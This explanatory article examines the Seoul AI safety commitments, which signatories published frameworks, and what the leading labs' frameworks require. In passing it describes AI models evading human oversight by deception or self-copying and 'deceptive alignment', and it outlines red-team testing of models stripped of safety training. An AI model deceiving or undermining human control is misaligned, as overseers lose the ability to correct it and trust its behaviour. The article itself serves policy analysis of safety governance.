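# Frontier safety frameworks of the smaller signatories of the Seoul AI commitments

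## What did AI companies promise at the Seoul summit?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen organisations made them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined in February 2025. Each mainly promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess severe risks from its AI models and keep those risks within limits. Some of the twenty signatories build the world's most capable models, but about half are smaller developers, and it was never quite clear how much of the text applied to them.

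### The summit and the Paris deadline

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that began six months earlier at Bletchley Park, in England. Governments made their own agreements there. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union as parties to a general declaration. A day later, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk.

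The companies' commitments were separate from both documents. The two host governments announced them on the opening day in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which listed sixteen companies. One was the Chinese company Zhipu AI. China's own government had declined to sign the leaders' declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation.

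Safety frameworks were still new at the time of the summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the concept to its own work in 2023 and the first such policy to September of that year. By the time of the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a framework, and the commitments drew on all three. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, said the companies had in effect agreed to write "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its own framework. The summit's new result was a promise from thirteen other organisations to write frameworks too.

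The signatories had until the next summit, which France was to host. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the dates as 10 and 11 February 2025, in Paris. The deadline suited one aim of the summit series, which was to give leading companies a venue to present their frameworks and improve on them, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

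France renamed the next summit the AI Action Summit and widened its scope. Beforehand, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on checking progress on earlier promises, including the frameworks. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the programme had no place for follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. The deadline therefore arrived without a public session that might have embarrassed a company with nothing to present.

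No law enforced the deadline either. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government press release but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The magazine asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

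### What the text requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit. The preamble also lists good practices such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and protecting against insider threats. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three headings called outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness towards outsiders.

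In Paragraph I, the companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In practice, much of this work consists of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds to compare the results with. A threshold marks the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon unless safeguards reliably stop the model from doing so. That ability is then a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must stay unreleased. A note to the text lets signatories base thresholds instead on estimates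 of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people will use the model, or other risk factors. The note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a promise to act "if risks become unacceptable" does not set one.

Under Paragraph II, a company must also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and monitor how close its models are getting to the thresholds. The commitments do not define "severe". The closest thing to a definition is in the ministers' statement of the following day. According to the UK government's summary, severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or from models able to evade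 human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying themselves. The companies did not sign that statement, so each was free to decide which dangers its framework would cover.

Paragraph III covers mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk. They may change how the model behaves, restrict who can use it, or protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it, which is why the commitments include robust security for weights, though only for *unreleased* ones. Some of the smaller signatories release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a matter of policy. Najwa Aaraj, who heads the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said in the press release announcing the commitments that the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. Because such developers cannot withdraw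 or secure the weights after release, most of the protection has to come before it.

Under paragraph IV, companies must set out explicit processes for a model that reaches a threshold, and may continue to develop and deploy it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment. The wording supports this, since it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for commercial pressure or competitors' actions. Paragraph IV also omits the phrase "as appropriate", which appears four times in the other seven paragraphs. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model is below it. If a signatory never set a threshold under paragraph II, paragraph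 IV would never take effect.

Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments as the science improves. Paragraph VI commits each company to keep to paragraphs I to V by building and reviewing internal governance and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This is a modest demand but easy to check, because a reader can see whether a framework identifies the person or committee who decides whether a model may go ahead.

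Under paragraph VII, companies should disclose publicly how they carry out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments.

Under Paragraph VIII, which covers external review, companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the risks of the models, judge whether the framework is adequate, and check whether the company follows it. The words "if at all" make this a duty to disclose, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

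The preamble also leaves the companies room to change their minds, provided that they publish updates with their reasons.

The forum post quoted earlier approved of the commitments' form but doubted the likely result. Its author worried that the paragraphs cannot settle the things that count, which are where a company sets its thresholds and whether its mitigations are good enough. The author also worried that most signatories employed nobody who worked on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and that people might not notice if one of them published an essentially meaningless framework. The post is a set of quick reactions and gives no staffing figures. But the point about thresholds follows from the text of the commitments, because a company can satisfy the wording of paragraph II with a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years.

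### Who signed

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official page for the text, lists one update, made on 7 February 2025, which added further organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit began the following Monday, which left any of the four without a framework three days to write one.

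| Group | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading frontier developers | Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI, xAI | |
| Other very large technology companies | Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics | Nvidia |
| Smaller signatories | Cohere, G42, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI |

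Which signatories count as "smaller" is a judgement. Here the term means companies that neither lead in frontier AI nor rank among the largest technology companies, so it includes Naver, which is large by most standards. It excludes xAI, which was barely a year old in May 2024 but builds models to compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Meta does the same and is also one of the largest technology companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Samsung are in the second group, the largest technology companies, because they have the resources to pay for a safety team, whatever the standing of their own models. IBM and Samsung were not placed there because they complied better. IBM's response to the commitments, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), describes the company's existing governance practices and sets no thresholds.

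The ten smaller signatories are a mixed group:

- Cohere is a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the commitments with a statement that listed disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns.
- G42 is a technology group based in Abu Dhabi.
- Inflection AI is an American start-up whose co-founders include Reid Hoffman, better known for LinkedIn.
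- Mistral AI, in Paris, is France's best-known developer of language models and has released many of them with open weights.
- Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and trains its own language models.
- The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, is a government-funded research centre that makes the open-weight Falcon models.
- Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, develops large language models with backing from Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi.
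- Magic is a Californian start-up that aims at artificial general intelligence by automating research and the writing of code.
- MiniMax, which Alibaba and Tencent also back, makes multimodal models and chatbots that play characters.
- 01.AI, the company of the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models.

### Does the promise bind a developer behind the frontier?

A note at the end of the commitments defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and limits every reference to models or systems to frontier ones. This limit doesn't change OpenAI's obligations, but it may exempt a developer whose best model is a year behind OpenAI's from nearly all of the commitments.

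A developer with no frontier models can argue that none of the commitments apply to it. Paragraph I requires it to assess its frontier models, and Paragraphs II to V concern thresholds, mitigations and processes for those same models. Paragraph VI requires adherence to the first five, and the last two require openness about the rest, so they would not apply either. The developer can also argue that it need not publish a framework, because the framework is supposed to demonstrate how the company has developed its frontier models responsibly. On this narrow reading, a signatory that had no frontier models and published nothing by February 2025 broke no promise.

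On the broad reading, every signatory promised to publish a framework. The sentence about publication applies to "the above organisations", gives a date, and makes no exception for companies that are behind. The UK government read it that way when it announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" if they had not already done so. Its closing press release a day later referred to "leading AI developers", but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had described all the signatories in much the same way. Outside observers have mostly applied the commitment to all the signatories too. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records six signatories with no framework, all of them smaller ones, and notes separately that IBM and Samsung published documents of another kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* adds those two to the six and concludes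 that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour their commitment.

The broad reading seems right about publication. If the narrow reading were correct, several of the original sixteen companies would have committed to almost nothing when they signed, and it is hard to see why two governments would have announced that as an achievement. The narrow reading is much stronger on the duties in paragraphs I to V, where the definition is explicit. The two readings are compatible, because a developer behind the frontier can be obliged to publish a framework by the deadline even if most of what the framework describes does not yet apply to it.

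METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers without frontier models. A developer that adopts it starts by running cheap benchmark tests of general ability and of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. It also confirms that it has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data. If a model scores too high, or the developer can no longer confirm this, it moves to more expensive measures, including thorough evaluations, stronger security and, where necessary, a halt. Lacking a frontier model was therefore a weak excuse for having nothing to publish, though it is still debatable whether governments should have asked such developers to sign.

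The template also avoids a problem with the Seoul definition, which compares each model with the best models of its time. A model that matched the best of May 2024 would have counted as frontier AI then but would fall well short of the definition two years later, even though it could do just as much harm. METR's example sets the threshold at the capabilities of early 2024 and keeps it there until the company publishes a change.

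## What do the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain?

Seoul signatories without a safety framework could study three existing ones: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow roughly the same plan, which the Seoul text borrowed from them. They set thresholds for a few dangers and require repeated tests, with stronger protections or a halt once a model reaches a threshold.

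The fair comparison for the smaller signatories' frameworks is with the versions in force when the Paris summit opened. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had taken effect in October 2024. OpenAI still relied on its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was almost fourteen months old. Three days before the summit, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) restated the framework's limit on further development. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Version 2.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), replaced it only six days before Paris, so a smaller company drafting its own document over the winter would have had the first version to work from.

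### Dangers and thresholds

All three companies worried about weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. They drew the line for weapons in much the same place, at a model that would turn an amateur into a threat. Anthropic's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use them. OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model scored "high" on weapons if it gave meaningfully better help to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 set the line at a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so make a mass-casualty attack substantially easier. (Its first version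 had covered only biological weapons.)

None of these definitions contains a number, so much depends on how "significantly" and "meaningfully" are interpreted. The companies were more exact about AI research. Anthropic's two tests were whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company and whether AI progress had doubled in speed. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that from about 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training added another factor of 3. Multiplying these gives growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years' progress in one year would therefore be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3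 was an informal estimate, so the result is much less precise than it looks, but outsiders can at least see what would meet the test. Google DeepMind's equivalent was a substantial acceleration from the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling.

The lists differed on a few risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for hacking, while Anthropic promised only to keep studying the risk. OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which it rated "high" if a model could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent". Anthropic left persuasion out because it thought the danger was too poorly understood. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added deceptive alignment, in which an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) called such problems theoretical, and Google DeepMind did not say how likely they were.

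### When the companies test

A company can't run all its dangerous capability evaluations every day, so it needs a rule for when to repeat them. OpenAI promised to test as often as necessary, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's rule was to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model after training. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks).

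Long gaps between tests are risky because a model might cross a threshold before the next round. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to address this by making its tests easier than the threshold, so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the dangerous level. If the tests worked as intended, the next round would take place before the model reached that level.

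Anthropic had originally promised to test every three months, but found that such a short interval forced its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 dropped numerical intervals altogether, and the company said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", which is hard for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind (2025) did report applying the framework when evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

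None of the three frameworks has a proximity trigger, a condition that postpones a safety duty until the developer's models come near the frontier or reach a set score. The three companies were building the frontier models, so they had little need for one.

### One threshold from test to safeguard

Anthropic's weapons threshold is the best example of a specific commitment. If the company trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested fully, it must carry out what it calls a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month.

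The testers first work out who might misuse the model and how. They then try to get dangerous help out of a version without its usual safety training, because a real attacker might trick the model into ignoring that training or steal the weights and remove it. They also give the model the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could provide. They must determine how much further someone with money, a year to spare and no specialist knowledge would get with the model than with what was online in 2023. Finally, they forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

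The findings go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to ensure that the company follows the policy. They decide whether the evidence shows that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If the company can't show that the model is safely below the threshold, it has to act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic expected that it could go for a substantial period without being able to show whether a model was dangerous or safe.

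A model that crosses the threshold needs two sets of safeguards, known together as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The first set limits misuse. Anthropic has to show, by having people attack the system, that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also has to monitor use and fix new weaknesses quickly. The second set protects the model weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not from a government that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected this security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, which would be three to five people at a start-up with fifty staff.

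Before release, Anthropic must also check that the model doesn't need the next level of safeguards, and it must share its decision and the evidence with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. It also promised to notify the US government once a model needed more than the baseline protections.

Anthropic conceded in a footnote that its ASL-3 attack tests might be impossible to pass if a company released the model's weights, because users could probably train the safeguards away. A developer that adopted the same standard probably could not release the weights of a model at this level.

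Google DeepMind chose weaker security for a similar threshold. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the protection of model weights on a five-level scale, and Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could help with CBRN weapons. It reasoned that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is sensible for theft by those people themselves, but it doesn't cover a more capable thief who passes the weights on. Google DeepMind reserved levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

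### When work must stop

If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it promised to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It also promised not to train any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place. Anthropic thought the harshest of these steps would rarely be necessary.

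OpenAI scored each model before and after adding mitigations. It could release a model only if the score after mitigations was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower, though work that made the model safer could always continue. For a model that was critically dangerous before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start on a dangerous task unless someone told it to. These limits are simple, but their effect depends heavily on who does the scoring. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave advice, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, if necessary without consulting the group, but the board could reverse it.

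Google DeepMind had the weakest rule of the three companies and weakened it further just before the Paris summit. Under the first version, if a model came too close to a threshold before the protections were ready, the company "would put on hold" further work or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, the response to such a model "may involve" a hold.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said their commitments might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind went further and said it might adopt its protocols only if other organisations adopted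 similar ones.

### Where the frameworks were vague

OpenAI described its own risk levels as "speculative", and its sample tests had blanks where the results should be. In one, professionals find "<X% more bugs" with the model's help. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the document clearly underspecified and said that OpenAI had not yet launched the risk scorecard it described. Google DeepMind's first version set out levels of security and deployment measures without matching them to the thresholds. Version 2.0 matched the security measures to the thresholds but left the decision on release to "the appropriate corporate governance body". For its most advanced level of deceptive behaviour, it proposed only future research.

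Even Anthropic's policy had large gaps. The company had not yet defined the thresholds above ASL-3, and it set no pass mark for the attack tests. It admitted it was unsure exactly where to put the weapons threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a more detailed list of worrying abilities but shared it only with bodies such as government safety institutes.

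Some of this vagueness reflected real uncertainty, because nobody knew how to measure these dangers well. It would be unfair to mark down a smaller signatory like Naver for having no numerical threshold for bioweapons when Anthropic had none either. Failing to set a schedule for tests, name a decision-maker or state a rule for stopping is a more serious fault, since the leading companies had shown that a company can do these things without settling the science.

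Checklists don't capture these differences very well. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each framework, including thresholds, conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations, and found all nine in all three companies' documents. A checklist like this helps readers spot what a framework lacks, but Google DeepMind's "may involve" wording and Anthropic's promise to pause training get the same mark.

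### How the frameworks have changed since Paris

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta of its *Preparedness Framework* with Version 2, which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracks persuasion. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, the framework now has two threshold levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The new weapons threshold also specifies the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes new reports on whether the safeguards work, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews before advising the company's leaders. OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the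 overall risk of severe harm.

In September, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers, promised to update the framework at least once a year, and extended its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. But it replaced the sentence about putting work on hold with a list of conditions under which it would accept the risk. One consideration is what other developers have already released. Google DeepMind reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". This may be true of a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the most careless one would set the standard for the rest.

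Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed two changes. The company now responds to some dangers earlier, when the possible harm is "significant" but not yet "severe", and it has raised its security standard for misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals. The second change brings it closer to what Anthropic promised in 2024. The post criticised the new section on governance, which doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

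Anthropic made the biggest change. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was never quite unconditional, because of its footnote about less careful rivals, but what was then an exception is now more or less the general policy. In return, the company offers more disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a roadmap for safety work, regular Risk Reports, external review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

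Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* gives the last of these, version 3.4, as the newest. A small company that had copied Anthropic's pause commitment in early 2025 and did not revise it would now have a stricter written commitment than Anthropic does.

The table compares the three frameworks as they stood at the Paris summit.

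| Feature | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI, beta | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | CBRN weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy | CBRN weapons; cyber attacks; AI research; deceptive alignment |
| Proximity trigger | None | None | None |
| Timing of evaluations | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements | As often as needed, including every doubling of effective compute | "Regularly" |
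| Safeguards on use | ASL-3 standard, with attack tests and monitoring | Mitigations that bring the risk down to "medium" | A reviewed argument that the safeguards are adequate |
| Security of model weights | Protection against most attackers other than states | Hardened security from "high" risk upwards | RAND level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the threshold |
| Rule for stopping | No training of equally or more capable models until security is in place; withdrawal from use if other measures fail | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" | Response "may involve" a hold |
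| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; the board can reverse | An unnamed corporate governance body |
| External review | Yearly check on whether the company followed its procedures | Independent audits of evaluations, at intervals the company sets | Outside testers and experts if needed |

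## Which smaller signatories published a framework before the Paris summit?

Three of the ten smaller signatories (Naver, Magic and G42) had published a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Cohere announced one the next day, and the other six had not published one.

| Company | Signed | Document | Date | Compared with 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 21 May 2024 | *AI Safety Framework* | 17 June 2024 | Nearly eight months before |
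| Magic | 7 February 2025 | *AGI Readiness Policy* | July 2024 | More than six months before |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | *Frontier AI Safety Framework* | 6 February 2025 | Four days before |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* | 11 February 2025 | One day after |
| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
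| Zhipu AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | None | – | – |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | None | – | – |

### Four documents in eight months

Naver announced its framework only 27 days after signing the commitments, so it had probably started writing before the summit. Its press release did not mention the commitments, and presented the framework as a more detailed successor to the company's 2021 AI ethics principles and a 2022 ethics consultation. Naver may also have borrowed from Google DeepMind's first framework, because it chose similar intervals for new tests. Naver's press release gives these as every three months or after a sixfold increase in "capabilities", whereas DeepMind measured the increase in computing power.

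Magic published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it joined the commitments on the Friday before the Paris summit. It therefore met the deadline, but its promise to publish a framework can't have been the reason it wrote one.

G42 (2025) presented its framework as part of its Seoul commitments. It credited METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, with helping to shape the framework. Cohere (2025) described its own framework as "part of several industry commitments", including those from Seoul.

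Cohere was on time if the deadline was the second day of the summit, but a day late if it was the first, 10 February, as the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) took it to be. The framework itself may be slightly older than the announcement, since Cohere's post refers to a framework that the company "has published". A one-day difference is minor, so the rest of this comparison counts Cohere as having published in time for the summit.

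Of the six companies without a framework, four had almost nine months to write one, but MiniMax and 01.AI had only three days. Their empty rows in the table are therefore weak evidence of how seriously they took the deadline. Short notice alone doesn't explain why the two still had no framework on a December 2025 copy of METR's list, since Nvidia had just as little notice and published a document by March 2025.

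### How the larger signatories compare

Naver was the first company to sign the commitments without a framework and then publish one. Anthropic already had a framework from September 2023, OpenAI from December 2023 and Google DeepMind from May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

Most of the larger companies waited until around the time of the summit to publish a framework. Meta and G42 published theirs in the week before it. The file name of Amazon's document, as METR links to it, contains "2-7" and "2-9", presumably for 7 and 9 February. The xAI document that METR cites was still a draft and has 20 February in its file name. Microsoft and Nvidia had published theirs by the time of METR's March 2025 report.

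Naver and Magic published their frameworks at least half a year before Meta and Amazon, which had far more money and staff, so a lack of resources can't have been a complete obstacle. Still, the smaller signatories did worse as a group. By March 2025, four of the ten had published a framework, compared with eight of the ten larger signatories. The other two larger signatories, IBM and Samsung, had at least published something.

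### Why published counts differ

An early-2025 copy of METR's list shows eleven signatories with a framework and seven without, including Nvidia. It puts IBM and Samsung in neither group. Nvidia's document brought the total to twelve in METR's March 2025 report, and it was still twelve in December. These figures are the most useful because METR names every company and links to each document, but they depend on a judgement about what counts as a framework.

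IBM published its document, which has "framework" in the title, on 7 February 2025. It lists the company's ethics principles, its methods for tracking data and models, and an October 2024 guide for users of its Granite language models. The guide covers preparing data, training, testing for weaknesses, and responding to feedback. Much of the remaining text is about IBM's open-source projects. IBM wrote that its approach "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives", but set no thresholds.

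Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung checks its models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a red team attack them in a separate test environment. If the team finds a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. These measures are sensible for consumer devices, but they don't address biological weapons or the loss of human control. Samsung may not have meant the framework as an answer to the commitments discussed here. *AI Ethics*, on Samsung's website, dates the framework to February 2025 and connects it with the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a different promise that the company made at the same summit.

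METR has described the two documents slightly differently. In its list, it says IBM summarised existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". In a footnote in the March report, it calls both companies' documents "similar" to the twelve, though it never adds them to the total.

Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the total from twelve signatories to fourteen, or from 60 to 70 per cent of the twenty. Neither is a smaller signatory, so the table above would stay the same. The standard matters more than the two extra companies, because if an account of ordinary AI governance were enough, any signatory with an ethics page could comply by retitling it. A stricter test would count only documents with capability thresholds, since the Seoul text requires thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.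 By that test, only two of the ten smaller signatories, Magic and G42, published a framework.

METR was right to leave out IBM and Samsung, because the signatories had promised a document focused on severe risks and neither company's document has that focus. Cohere is the most borderline of the twelve. It said it was "not focused on speculative risks", and METR noted that its framework concentrates on risks to its business customers. It is reasonable to count Cohere among the companies that published something by the deadline, but its inclusion is not evidence of what its framework requires.

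A strict definition may also explain the lowest count. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues reported that only four companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. They left out Naver without giving a reason, although its framework was by then three months old, and they must have counted it among the 13 further signatories that had yet to publish one. Naver's subject matter should have met their definition, which centres on catastrophic risk, because Naver had named the "severe disempowerment of the human species" as one of its two main concerns. They also expected a framework to set risk thresholds, which might have ruled Naver out. They may equally have missed the document, which Naver had announced on its own technology channel.

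*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) slightly overcounts the companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, putting the number at twelve. That matches METR's total, but three of the twelve had published before the summit and only revised their frameworks afterwards. The other nine published their first frameworks after Seoul, including Magic, which had not yet signed the commitments.

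The Midas Project counted ten of the original sixteen companies as falling short, but this is not a count of companies without a published framework. A company could publish one and still fail for omitting something the commitments required.

### Had twelve companies published by December 2024?

Some online summaries are much more favourable. Longterm Wiki's *Seoul AI Safety Summit Declaration* puts compliance at 75 per cent, saying that 12 of the 16 original signatories had published frameworks by December 2024.

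The dates rule this out. At the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver had frameworks. G42, Cohere, Meta, Amazon, IBM and Samsung all published their documents in February 2025, and xAI was still working from a draft that month. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. That accounts for fifteen of the sixteen. Even if the remaining company, Microsoft, had already published, the total would have been five, or 31 per cent. (Magic had a policy by then too, but it was not one of the sixteen.)

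The mistake probably began with METR's count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)*, posted on 9 December 2025, puts the number of companies with frameworks at twelve. Longterm Wiki cites METR for the same number and last edited its page on 28 December 2025, according to the page's source file. Someone seems to have written the wrong year. Changing the year to 2025 would not fix the percentage, because METR's twelve include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen. The correct figure is either 12 of 20 or 10 of 16.

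The wiki's table doesn't support its total either. It marks thirteen companies as having published a framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, which METR lists as having none.

### What early publication shows

Naver and Magic deserve some credit for publishing their frameworks without immediate pressure. Naver could have waited another seven months, as Meta did, and Magic had not promised to publish one. They also showed that a developer outside the leading group could produce some kind of framework quickly.

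But both documents were short and left much of the work for later. Magic described the abilities that worried it and gave what it called illustrative levels of danger, but it had not yet designed detailed tests for them. It promised to do so, with expert advice, before deploying "frontier coding models". Naver planned to work with foreign governments and companies to identify risks particular to different cultures, and to develop benchmarks that reflected them.

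METR's March 2025 checklist of nine elements gives a rough idea of how much was missing from these policies. METR found seven of the elements in Magic's policy and five in Naver's. Naver's lacked capability thresholds, measures to protect model weights, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to test for a model's full abilities. G42's policy, published more than half a year later, had all nine. Cohere's, the last of the four to be published, had three.

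These scores deserve only limited weight. METR had advised G42, so G42's framework was likely to include the elements that METR considers standard. The scoring also involves judgement. By December 2025, METR credited Cohere with a fourth element, although METR's list shows no revision of Cohere's document. But the gap between Naver and G42 is wide, and their publication dates help explain it. By February 2025, G42 could draw on METR's first comparison of the leading companies' frameworks and on the grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues, neither of which existed when Naver published.

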